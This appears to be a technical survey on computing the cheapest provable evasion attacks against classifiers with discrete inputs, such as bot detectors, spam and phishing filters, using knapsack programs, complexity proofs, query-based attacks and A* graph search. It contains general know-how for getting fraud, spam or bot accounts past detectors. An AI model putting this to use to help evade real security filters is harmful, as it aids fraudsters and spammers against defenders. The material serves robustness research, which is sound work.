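# Provably cheapest evasion attacks on classifiers with discrete inputs

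## The problem of the cheapest evasion

An evasion attack changes an input to an already trained classifier so that the classifier makes the wrong decision. For example, a detector may label Twitter accounts as bot or human based on facts such as the account's age in days and its number of replies. The owner of a bot account wants the label "human" with as few changes as possible, since every change takes time or money. Spammers, card fraudsters and malware authors have the same aim when they try to get past filters.

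A changed account that the detector misclassifies is an adversarial example. Finding one is often easy, but finding the cheapest one and proving that nothing cheaper exists is harder. That proof is useful to defenders because a successful $30 attack doesn't rule out a $3 one.

### Scores, goals and feasible inputs

A binary classifier of this kind computes a score f(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold θ. It outputs 1, here "bot", if f(x) > θ, and 0 otherwise. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) covers scores of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the raw input into a list of numbers, w holds one weight for each, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks all fit this form. The sigmoid function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) converts a score into a confidence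 between 0 and 1, so a threshold of θ = 0 corresponds to a confidence of 50%.

Kulynych and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy bot detector that reads only an account's age in days and its number of replies. The owner may raise or lower either number by one, at a cost of 1 per step. They give no weights, so suppose the score is 2.4 − 0.01 × days − 0.4 × replies, with a threshold of 0. An account that is 100 days old and has one reply scores 1.0, or 73% confidence that it is a bot. Three more replies lower the score to −0.2 and flip the label.

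Flipping the decision is the weakest goal an attacker can have. An owner who worries that the detector will soon change may want a margin, such as a "human" label with at least 75% confidence. The score must then fall to about −1.10 or lower, which in the toy detector requires adding six replies instead of three.

A formula like this can use categories only once they are written as numbers. One-hot encoding writes a category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With four possible devices, the second becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and the third (0, 0, 1, 0). In their real bot detector, Kulynych and colleagues sort each count into one of 20 buckets and one-hot encode the bucket. Moving an account up one bucket switches one position off and another on, and so does moving it up nine. They therefore count the single-bucket steps along the way instead of comparing the first vector with the last.

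Not every vector describes something real. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models for tabular data and describes the constraints on such data. An attacker cannot change some features, such as date of birth. Others have a fixed range or list of values, such as age, which is a whole number between 0 and 120. Still others depend on each other, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. An input is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints of its domain.

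The problem can now be stated in one line:

minimise C(x, x′) over all feasible x′ that meet the attacker's goal.

Here x is the attacker's starting input, x′ is a candidate replacement and C(x, x′) is the total cost of turning x into x′. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of C over all feasible inputs that meet the attacker's goal, and it counts as infinite if there are none. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) calls finding this minimum the optimal evasion problem. In most versions, C is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Kulynych and colleagues instead add up the costs along a chain of permitted changes, which they represent as a path in a transformation graph.

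A related version of the problem fixes a budget ε and looks for any successful attack that costs at most ε. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, prefer this version because tools for training robust models already exist for it. They also let the budget differ between inputs, because a fraudster who stands to gain g from a transaction will spend up to g minus his required profit margin. Knowing the minimal adversarial cost solves this version for every budget, since an attack within ε exists exactly when the minimum is at most ε.

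### Why image-style perturbations fit badly

The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from images. The attacker changes each pixel slightly and keeps the total change below a limit so that a person doesn't notice it. The size of the change is measured with an Lp norm. L0 counts the changed features, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. The attacker typically finds the change by following the gradient of the classifier's error, which assumes that every feature can change by any small amount.

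Relaxation lets discrete features take any real value, so in a detector that reads counts and categories it produces vectors that match no real input. It can turn the device (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0), which is 60% one phone model and 40% another, or make a count negative. It also underestimates the cheapest attack on the toy detector, putting it at 2.5 extra replies. An account can't post half a reply, so the true minimum is 3.

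The norms lose much of their meaning on discrete inputs. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, L1 and L2 reduce to L0 on yes/no features, while L∞ equals 1 for every attack, whether it flips one feature or fifty. L0 still counts the changed features, but it ignores what each change means. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status goes from "employed" to "unemployed": the L0 distance is only 1, but the result is a different application. Kireev and colleagues question whether closeness matters at all. In their example, a fraudster makes a $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether switching to an iPhone would be "imperceptible", and the fraudster does not care. If a $2,000 payment gets through, the attack has worked, however visible the change.

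The fraudster cares about price, and prices vary a great deal. Kulynych and colleagues found online services that charged about $2 to write a tweet or a reply and about $0.025 for a like or a retweet, which means changing one feature of an account can cost 80 times as much as changing another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than he can rent new hosting servers. They also observe that removing a signature from a program is easier than adding one from Microsoft, so the direction of a change matters too. Even numeric features come in different units and ranges, so the experiments in *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks against neural networks for tabular data, measure each change relative to the feature's own spread.

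A weighted L1 norm gives each feature its own weight per unit of change, which is good enough for many problems. But it cannot weight an increase differently from a decrease, because a norm assigns the same length to a change and its reverse. Some researchers who know the faults of the image-style model still use it because it is convenient. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers edit features directly, that features are continuous and that an Lp norm limits the changes. The researchers still train their own detector against changes inside an L∞ ball around the feature vector, because generating real paraphrases is too complex.

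The defender has to assign a cost to each change but rarely knows what an attacker pays. Kireev and colleagues argue that exact figures are unnecessary. Estimates that are certain to be too low are enough, because a detector that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one who pays more for the same changes. The detector may still be evaded if the defender sets a cost too high or leaves out a kind of change.

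### Spam filters and the origin of the formulation

The priced version of the problem is older than the norm-bounded one. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up a contribution from each feature and flags the message when the total score passes a threshold. The adversary pays a set price to change a feature from one value to another, and each change lowers the score by a known amount. To evade the filter, the changes must together lower the score by at least its gap from the threshold, and each feature can be given only one new value. Dalvi and colleagues wrote the search for the cheapest such set of changes as an integer linear program with yes/no variables, and called its solution the message's "minimum cost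 camouflage".

The adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' model disguises a spam message only if doing so costs less than the message's delivery is worth. In the experiments a delivery was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1, which limited the spammer to about 20 added words. Of the 481 spam messages in one test collection, the ordinary filter missed 94 when they were unaltered, all 481 after the adversary added words, and 408 when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms. A second filter, built to anticipate the added words, reduced the misses under that attack to 93. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary plays exactly the predicted strategy.

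Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the other half of that assumption. Spammers do not usually know a filter's weights. The attacker in their model can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks, starting from one blocked message and one accepted message. Lowd and Meek gave the minimal adversarial cost its name and defined it as the lowest cost a(x) among all inputs that the classifier accepts as harmless. Their cost function is a weighted sum of differences:

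a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the price of altering feature i. Deleting the name of the product, for instance, should cost more than deleting most other words. How many queries such an attacker needs depends on the type of feature and on the prices.

The attackers in the two papers are at opposite ends of a scale of knowledge that the field still uses. A white-box attacker, such as the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper, knows the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only query the model. Many papers add a grey-box attacker with partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the parameters. A lower bound on a white-box attacker's cost also holds for a black-box attacker with the same moves and costs, because knowing less never makes an attack cheaper. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore give their attacker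 unlimited information.

Both papers also place the attack in feature space, the set of vectors that the classifier takes as input. The problem space consists of the messages, accounts and programs from which software computes those vectors. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that an attacker may not know how an object maps to its vector, but set this difficulty aside as specific to each domain. It matters again whenever a result about vectors is applied to a working system.

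Kireev and colleagues recount that researchers largely abandoned the cost-based formulation for Lp norms after the discovery of adversarial images. Researchers have since returned to it for security data. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 30 website features that each take the value −1 (suspicious), 0 or +1 (legitimate). The attacker can only raise these values. A step costs 1 if the operator of a phishing site can make the change within a day, as with the site's links, and 4 if it takes weeks, as with the age of the domain. On 300 phishing sites that four types of classifier had all caught, the median minimal cost of evasion was 2 for every type. Depending on the classifier, 82% to 96% of the edits were to three features.

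### Four claims about the cost of an attack

Papers on evasion make four different claims about cost that are easy to confuse. The toy account, which is 100 days old and has one reply, is enough to distinguish them.

1. An attack exists at a certain cost. The owner posts five more replies and the label flips, so the minimal adversarial cost is at most 5. This is an upper bound, and anyone can check it by running the classifier once.
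2. No attack costs less than a certain amount. No step lowers the score by more than 0.4, so two steps leave it at 0.2 or above. Every attack therefore costs at least 3. This is a lower bound. It needs an argument about all possible attacks, and it does not by itself show that an attack at cost 3 exists.
3. The attack found is the cheapest. Three more replies flip the label at a cost of 3, which equals the lower bound. Nothing is left between the two bounds, and the attack is provably minimal.
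4. The attack costs at most k times the minimum. With a lower bound of 3, the five-reply attack costs at most 5/3 of the minimum, or about 1.67 times as much.

Some algorithms are guaranteed to find, for every input, an attack that costs at most k times the minimum, with k fixed in advance. Lowd and Meek defined this weaker goal for cases where the exact minimum is infeasible to find, and *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson et al., 2010) extended their query-based results on near-minimal attacks to a wider class of classifiers. The guarantee also helps the defender. If an algorithm with k = 2 returns an attack that costs 10, no attack costs less than 5.

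An attacker can do much better in practice than the guaranteed factor. For filters with yes/no features and equal costs, Lowd and Meek proved that their algorithm finds an attack costing at most twice the minimum. They then tested it on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Because they knew the filters' weights, they could compute the true minimum. The median attack cost 10% to 17% more than the minimum, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst cost 50% more. The factor of 2 also holds for untested filters of this kind, but the measured percentages may not.

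The most common mistake is to treat a failed search as a lower bound on the cost of evasion. An approximate method that gives up after 5,000 tries doesn't rule out the attacks it didn't try. Even an exhaustive search rules out only the attacks it covers. Allagan and colleagues search every combination of edits up to a total cost of 18 and record the minimal cost as infinite when they find no evasion. In those cases, the search proves only that the minimal cost is above 18, so an attack at 19 may still exist.

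All four claims hold for one input, one model, one list of allowed changes and one set of costs. If the list grows, an upper bound still holds because the attack behind it still works, but a lower bound may fail because a new change may allow a cheaper attack. Allagan and colleagues allow only edits that remove signs of phishing, and they note that an attacker who could also add misleading signs of legitimacy might succeed at a lower cost. For that attacker, their exact median of 2 is only an upper bound.

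## When the exact minimum can be computed

A classifier with 100 yes/no features has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30, which is too many to score individually. Proving that an attack is minimal therefore requires an algorithm that rules out most inputs without scoring them. Whether a fast one exists depends on the type of classifier and the weight assigned to each change.

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems are at least as hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete or NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

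### Linear scores and the knapsack problem

The easiest case is a linear score f(x) = w·x + b over yes/no features that the attacker can change independently. Flipping feature i lowers the score by gᵢ regardless of the other features, where gᵢ is wᵢ if the feature is currently 1 and −wᵢ if it is 0. The label changes once the gᵢ of the flipped features add up to at least the gap between the score and the threshold.

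If every flip costs the same, the attacker can find the minimum by sorting the flips by gain and making them from largest to smallest until the gap is closed. If this takes k flips, the k − 1 largest gains were not enough to close the gap, so no attack with fewer than k flips can succeed. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give essentially this procedure for perceptrons, which are classifiers with a linear score and a threshold. They study how to explain decisions, for instance by finding the smallest change that would get a rejected paper accepted. They call this the "minimum change required", which equals the minimal adversarial cost when every flip costs 1. Lowd and Meek found the true minimum in their spam test in the same way.

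The argument fails if the features are not independent. In a one-hot encoding, switching one position on means switching another off, so the flips with the largest gains may not be possible together.

When changes have different prices, choosing them in order of score reduction, or of reduction per dollar, can miss the cheapest attack. Suppose the score must fall by 10. Change A lowers it by 8 and costs $4, while B and C each lower it by 5 and cost $3. Both methods pick A and then B, for $7, but B and C together lower the score by exactly 10 for $6.

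In general the attacker has to solve

minimise Σ cᵢzᵢ subject to Σ gᵢzᵢ ≥ gap, with each zᵢ either 0 or 1,

where cᵢ is the price of change i and zᵢ = 1 means making it. This is the minimum-knapsack problem. The ordinary knapsack problem asks for the most valuable load within a weight limit, and this version asks for the cheapest load that reaches a required weight. Dalvi and colleagues point out that their spammer's problem is NP-hard, since the ordinary knapsack problem reduces to it.

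It is a mild kind of hardness, because dynamic programming solves the problem quickly when the gains are small whole numbers. Let M(i, r) be the lowest price of lowering the score by at least r using only the first i changes. The attacker either skips change i or makes it, so

M(i, r) = min{ M(i − 1, r), cᵢ + M(i − 1, r − gᵢ) }.

With the changes in the order A, B, C, the answer is M(3, 10) = min{ M(2, 10), 3 + M(2, 5) }. Lowering the score by 10 using only A and B costs $7, and lowering it by 5 costs $3, so the minimum is min{7, 3 + 3} = $6.

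Real weights are not small whole numbers, so Dalvi and colleagues first round the scores to a grid. Their running time is proportional to the gap, measured in grid steps, times the total number of feature values. A gap of 5 on a grid of 0.001 is 5,000 steps, which is easy to handle. A grid fine enough for weights with 30 digits would take too many steps, so the fast method doesn't contradict the hardness result. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but an analyst can control the direction of the error. If she rounds every gain up and the gap down, every real attack still succeeds in the rounded problem, so the rounded minimum is a lower bound on the true one. Rounding the other way gives an upper bound. If the two bounds agree, they equal the true minimum.

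A cruder lower bound takes one division. No change in the example closes more than 2 points of the gap per dollar, so closing a gap of 10 costs at least $5. Dalvi and colleagues use this bound to skip messages that would certainly cost more to disguise than their delivery is worth. The bound is exact for continuous features. Lowd and Meek show that if the score is linear and the attacker pays per unit of change, he needs to alter only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost. The knapsack problem arises only because a yes/no feature can flip just once. If the attacker could buy 1.25 units of A, he would close the gap for exactly $5.

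### One tree and many trees

The exact minimum is also easy to compute for a single decision tree. Each leaf corresponds to a list of conditions on the features, and the cheapest way to reach it is to change only the features that violate a condition. An analyst can compute this cost for every leaf with the desired label and choose the lowest.

Barceló and colleagues extend this to free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. No path in such a diagram tests the same feature twice. A diagram may contain too many paths to list, so the algorithm works upwards from the leaves. A leaf gets the value 0 if it has the desired label and infinity if it doesn't. At every other node, the algorithm takes the value at the end of each of the two branches, adds 1 if following that branch means flipping the feature, and keeps the smaller result. The value at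 the root is the minimum number of flips. If some flips count more than others, the algorithm adds the weight of the flip instead of 1, and the root gives the minimum total weight.

Tree ensembles are much harder because the trees share features, so the conditions for the best leaf in one tree may rule out the best leaf in another. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble has any input with f(x) > 0, even with no limit on how much the attacker may change the original input.

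Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Kantchelian and colleagues turn a formula with m clauses into an ensemble of m trees:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
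2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after the other. Exactly one path through the tree corresponds to the clause being false.
3. The leaf at the end of that path has the value −m. Every other leaf has the value 1.

Take the formula (a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c), so that m = 2. The first clause is false only if a and b are false and c is true. The second is false only if a is true and b and c are false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the eight possible inputs score as follows:

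| a, b, c | First tree | Second tree | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| the other six | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score is positive for exactly the six assignments that satisfy the formula. With any number of clauses, the score is still positive only for satisfying assignments. If all m clauses are true, every tree outputs 1 and the score is m. If any clause is false, its tree outputs −m and the other trees add at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1. The negative value must be large because, in a formula with 13 clauses, a leaf worth only −1 would leave the score at 11 with one clause false.

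An algorithm that quickly found adversarial examples for every tree ensemble would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which is impossible if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. The proof doesn't depend on the cost function, so it applies to all of them. Under the same assumption, it also rules out a fast algorithm that always comes within some factor k of the minimum, however large k is, because such an algorithm would still have to return an adversarial example whenever one exists. Kantchelian and colleagues say that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be much easier to solve than those built for the proof, and they compute exact minimums for trained ensembles with a MILP solver.

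### Neural networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) study neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. They prove, again by a reduction from 3-SAT, that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an attack exists is a special case, with conditions such as "the score is above the threshold".

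Their building block computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of true parts in a clause. The result is 1 if the clause has at least one true part and 0 if it has none. A negated variable enters the sum as 1 − x. Combining the blocks for all the clauses gives a classifier with a single hidden layer:

f(x) = 0.5 − Σ max(0, 1 − s), summed over the clauses.

For the two-clause formula above, the input (1, 0, 0) makes the second clause false and scores −0.5, while every satisfying assignment scores 0.5.

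Katz and colleagues work with continuous inputs, so their proof requires an extra step that forces each input close to 0 or 1. The published version computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This doesn't work, because an input of 0.5 gives 0 and passes. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 then pass. The step is unnecessary for detectors with yes/no features.

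A defender might object that these proofs make it hard to find any adversarial example, while in practice she has plenty of inputs from both classes. The minimum can be hard to compute even then. Barceló and colleagues prove that the minimum change required is NP-complete for ReLU networks by a reduction from vertex cover. That problem asks for the smallest set of points in a network of points and lines that touches every line, like the fewest street corners from which cameras can watch every street. The same kind of classifier can express it, with one feature per corner and one term per street:

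f(x) = 0.5 − Σ max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v), summed over the streets, where u and v are the corners at the ends of a street.

The starting input has no cameras and a negative score. Putting a camera on every corner makes the score positive, so one adversarial example is known from the start. The one with the fewest changes, however, puts cameras on the smallest set of corners that covers every street. Tree ensembles can express the same problem, with one tree per street and only two splits in each tree.

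If the minimum is known to be small, trying every combination of features may be feasible. Among 1,000 features there are about 500,000 pairs, but more than 10^23 sets of ten. Barceló and colleagues use a branch of complexity theory that treats the number of allowed changes as a separate, small quantity. They find that the problem is strictly harder in this sense for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under an unproved assumption common in the field and with limits on the precision of the weights.

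All these theorems concern the worst case. They imply that any fast exact method will fail on some instances, but not that it will fail on a particular defender's detector. Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a naive method could face 2^300 cases. Their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs and proved several properties of these networks, including that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the advice. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, make the same point about solvers in general, citing measurements that MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms as well as better hardware.

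### Near-minimal attacks from queries alone

The algorithms described so far require the classifier's weights or trees. Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two guarantee holds for a spammer who can only query the filter, provided the filter is linear, its features are yes/no, and all changes have equal costs.

The algorithm starts with a message that the filter accepts and lists the changes that would turn the spammer's intended message into it. It then repeatedly tries to undo one change or replace two changes with one new change, keeping the result whenever the filter still accepts the message. Each success reduces the number of changes by one, and the algorithm stops when neither move works.

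A counting argument gives the factor of two. Suppose the algorithm has stopped at an attack with more than 2s changes, although the cheapest attack needs only s. For simplicity, assume that the two attacks share no changes. The s changes of the cheapest attack together close the gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/s of it. If any one change is removed from the algorithm's attack, at least 2s changes remain, and they fail to close the gap, since otherwise the algorithm would have undone the removed change. If 2s of these remaining changes are split into s pairs, at least one pair closes less than 1/s of the gap. Replacing that pair with the change from the cheapest attack that closes at least 1/s would give a message that the filter accepts, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

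The argument counts changes, so it requires every change to have the same cost. If costs differ, one new change may cost more than the two it replaces.

The spammer never learns the filter's weights, and in general he couldn't do so efficiently. Lowd and Meek prove that with yes/no features it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature can affect the decision. For example, if one feature has weight 0.5 and all the other weights and the threshold are whole numbers, that feature matters only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether such a subset exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

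The number of queries is polynomial but can be large. In Lowd and Meek's spam test, the median ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. An attacker who sends that many messages to a test account may well attract attention.

The guarantee is stronger for continuous features, where Lowd and Meek's attacker can get as close to the minimum as he likes, even with unequal prices, because he only has to find the single best feature. Nelson et al. generalise their results to convex-inducing classifiers, which split the feature space into two classes, one of which is convex. A convex class contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Examples are linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. Reconstructing the boundary of such a classifier is hard in general, so the attacker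 searches directly for a cheap input on the other side. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required accuracy. But the guarantee doesn't directly apply to discrete inputs, because the line between two neighbouring yes/no vectors contains no other feasible point.

### Greedy search and diminishing returns

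Some attackers want the strongest effect they can get within a fixed limit on changes to the input. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) study an attacker who can replace at most m features of an input, such as words in a document, and wants to raise the score of a target label as far as possible. They prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, even for some convex score functions. The obvious approximate method is greedy search, which makes the most helpful replacement, then the most helpful one given the first, and so on.

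If replacements have diminishing returns, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest score gain possible within a budget of m replacements. Let F(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by replacing only features in the set S. Returns diminish if F is submodular, meaning that adding a feature to a small set always raises F by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Each greedy step then closes at least 1/m of the distance between the current score and the best score possible within the budget. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original distance remains, which is always less than 1/e. Linear scores over independent features are a special case in which returns don't diminish at all, so greedy search is the same as sorting features by gain and finds the exact optimum.

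The guarantee concerns the score gained within a budget, not the number of replacements needed to flip the label. If the gap is 8 points and the best 20 replacements would gain 10, greedy search is guaranteed to gain only about 6.3, so it may fail even though a successful attack exists within the budget. A defender can still use the theorem to get a lower bound on the number of replacements if greedy search gains little enough. With the same gap, if greedy search gains only 4 points with 20 replacements, no 20 replacements can gain more than 4/0.63, or about 6.3 points. That is less than the gap, so every successful attack needs at least 21.

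This reasoning is valid only if F is submodular, which Lei and colleagues prove for two narrow types of text classifier. One is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. The windows must not overlap, the weights of the last layer must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that lower no filter's response. The network also has no softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The other type is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and updates an internal state. This state must be a single number, two of the network's weights must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and must be concave, which means that it never gets steeper. The common ReLU function doesn't qualify because it gets steeper at zero. In their experiments, Lei and colleagues also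 attack a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, to which neither theorem applies.

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (2020) criticises these restrictions because they limit the choice of classifier and can reduce its accuracy. It replaces strict submodularity with a submodularity ratio γ. For each group of changes, the sum of their separate gains is divided by their combined gain, and γ is the lowest result over all groups and starting points. If two changes gain 1 point each separately but 4 points together, their ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain, which is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and less than 10% for γ = 0.1.

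The paper also derives a lower bound on γ from the shape of the classifier's score function. The bound is higher for functions that are smooth or close to concave. If the score is strongly concave, with curvature always between two positive numbers m and M, γ is at least m/M. For other functions, the bound gets weaker as the number of allowed changes grows. A high γ means that greedy search comes close to the best attack, but that attack may be weak. A low γ removes the guarantee but doesn't make the classifier safer, because greedy search may still work well and another method may work better.

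## Graph search with an admissible heuristic

Each exact method described so far works for one kind of classifier, such as a linear score or a single tree. Kulynych and colleagues instead represent the changes an attacker can make as a graph and search it for the cheapest path from his input to an adversarial example. A route planner solves the same problem when it looks for the shortest route between two towns. Exploring every direction equally takes too long on a large map, so the planner estimates the distance left and tries the most promising roads first. A* search does this and still guarantees the shortest route, provided the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

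### The transformation graph

A transformation graph has a node for every feasible input the attacker can produce and a directed edge for every change he can make in one step. Each edge has a positive cost. The analyst defines the graph before the search starts, usually as a rule that lists the possible changes to any input. The full graph is often too large to store, so the search builds only the parts it reaches.

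A path through the graph is a chain of changes, and its cost is the sum of its edge costs. The cost C(x, x′) of turning x into x′ is the lowest cost of any path from x to x′. A goal test checks whether a node meets the attacker's aim, such as being labelled "human" with at least 75% confidence. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any path from the attacker's input to a node that passes the test.

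A graph can include a change without its reverse, which a norm cannot do. If an attacker can pay people to write replies but cannot delete any, the graph has edges that add replies and none that remove them. In the graph for Kulynych and colleagues' bot detector, each one-bucket step has weight 2, the L1 distance between the one-hot vectors before and after it. Moving up three buckets therefore has a total weight of 6, although the L1 distance between the first and last vectors is only 2.

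Graph search needs discrete nodes, so continuous features must be restricted to a grid of values. Kireev and colleagues, who use the same kind of graph for tabular data, point out that a coarser grid makes the search faster but may miss cheaper attacks between the grid points. The minimum cost on the grid is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum cost for an attacker who can choose any value.

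As an illustration, take an invented detector with three yes/no flags and the score 4A + 3B + 2C − 4. It outputs "bot" if the score is above 0. The attacker's account has all three flags on and scores 5. He can only switch flags off, which costs 3 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. The graph has eight nodes:

| Flags removed | Cost | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 | bot |
| A | 3 | 1 | bot |
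| B | 2 | 2 | bot |
| C | 2 | 3 | bot |
| A and B | 5 | −2 | human |
| A and C | 5 | −1 | human |
| B and C | 4 | 0 | human |
| A, B and C | 7 | −4 | human |

The cheapest attack removes B and C and costs 4. Greedy search misses it, as in the knapsack example. It removes A and then B if it ranks removals by score reduction, or B and then A if it ranks them by reduction per unit of cost. Either way, the attack costs 5.

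### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps two lists. The open list holds nodes that the search has reached but not yet explored, and the closed list holds those it has explored. The search also records g, the cost of the cheapest path found so far, for every node it has reached. It proceeds as follows:

1. Put the attacker's input on the open list with g = 0.
2. Remove the node v with the lowest priority value from the open list.
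3. If v passes the goal test, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, move v to the closed list and expand it, which means generating every node v′ that is one edge away.
5. For each v′, add the cost of the edge to g(v). If v′ is new, or if this path is cheaper than the recorded one, record the new cost and put v′ on the open list, even if it was already on the closed list.
6. Go back to step 2. If the open list is empty, the attacker cannot reach any adversarial example.

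The closed list prevents a lot of repeated work. Removing B and then C produces the same account as removing C and then B, so the search should not explore it twice.

Kulynych and colleagues call this general scheme BF*, after Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A*, who studied a large family of such algorithms. The members of the family differ mainly in how they rank the open list. A* search, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, uses

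p(v′) = g(v) + cost(v, v′) + h(v′).

The first two terms together are the cost of reaching v′ through v. The last is the heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost from v′ to the nearest adversarial example. Textbooks usually write f instead of p, but here f already denotes the classifier's score.

The table of ranking rules in Kulynych and colleagues' paper gives cost(v, v′) + h(v′) for A* and cost(v, v′) for uniform-cost search. Both rules omit g(v), so taken literally they ignore the cost of every step before the last. Suppose an attacker can evade a detector either with one change that costs 3 or with two changes that cost 2 each. Under the literal rule, uniform-cost search ranks both steps of the second attack at 2, ahead of the first attack at 3, and returns an attack that costs 4. With g(v) included, the two-step attack ranks at 4 and the search returns the one that costs 3.

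### One scheme, many attacks

The common search algorithms are all versions of this scheme. They differ in the ranking rule and in how many nodes they keep on the open list:

| Algorithm | Ranks nodes by | Keeps | Cost of the attack it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | g | all | the minimum |
| A* search | g + h | all | the minimum, if h is admissible |
| Weighted A* | g + k × h, with k above 1 | all | at most k times the minimum, if h is admissible |
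| Greedy best-first search | h | all | no guarantee |
| Beam search | any of these rules | the best few | no guarantee |
| Hill climbing | any of these rules | the best one | no guarantee |

Uniform-cost search explores inputs in order of cost, so the first adversarial example it removes from the open list has the lowest cost, but it uses no information about which changes help. Greedy best-first search uses that information but ignores the cost of the changes already made. With a heuristic proportional to the score, it removes A first in the three-flag example, at a cost of 5. Beam search and hill climbing need much less memory and time because they discard most nodes, but they can't return to a discarded node that turns out to lie on the lowest-cost path.

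Kulynych and colleagues show that many earlier attacks fit this scheme, each with its own allowed changes, costs, heuristic and list size. Of the eight they tabulate, five use hill climbing. These include attacks that replace words to fool text classifiers, one that flips yes/no features of malware, and one that alters people's app data to hide their private attributes. HotFlip, which changes characters or words in a text, uses beam search. Another text attack uses best-first search and can backtrack. Only the eighth, which changes the categories in a credit application, is guaranteed to find the minimum-cost change, because its exhaustive search is equivalent to uniform-cost search.

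The hill-climbing attacks choose their next step using either the model's gradient or its reported confidence. Both are useful for ranking changes, but neither is a lower bound on the remaining cost, so even a full A* search with these heuristics could miss the minimum. The integer program that Dalvi and colleagues used for spam does not fit this graph-search scheme, and neither do evolutionary algorithms, which evolve a population of candidate inputs.

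### A heuristic from the relaxed problem

A heuristic h is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. The heuristic h = 0 is admissible but turns A* into uniform-cost search. If h equaled the exact remaining cost, A* would expand only nodes on cheapest paths, but computing that h means solving the original problem.

Kulynych and colleagues get a heuristic between these extremes by solving an easier problem, in which features can take any real value. They assume that the cost of each edge is the distance between its two inputs in some norm, which may weight the features differently. The heuristic h(x) is the distance, in the same norm, from x to the nearest real-valued point that meets the attacker's goal.

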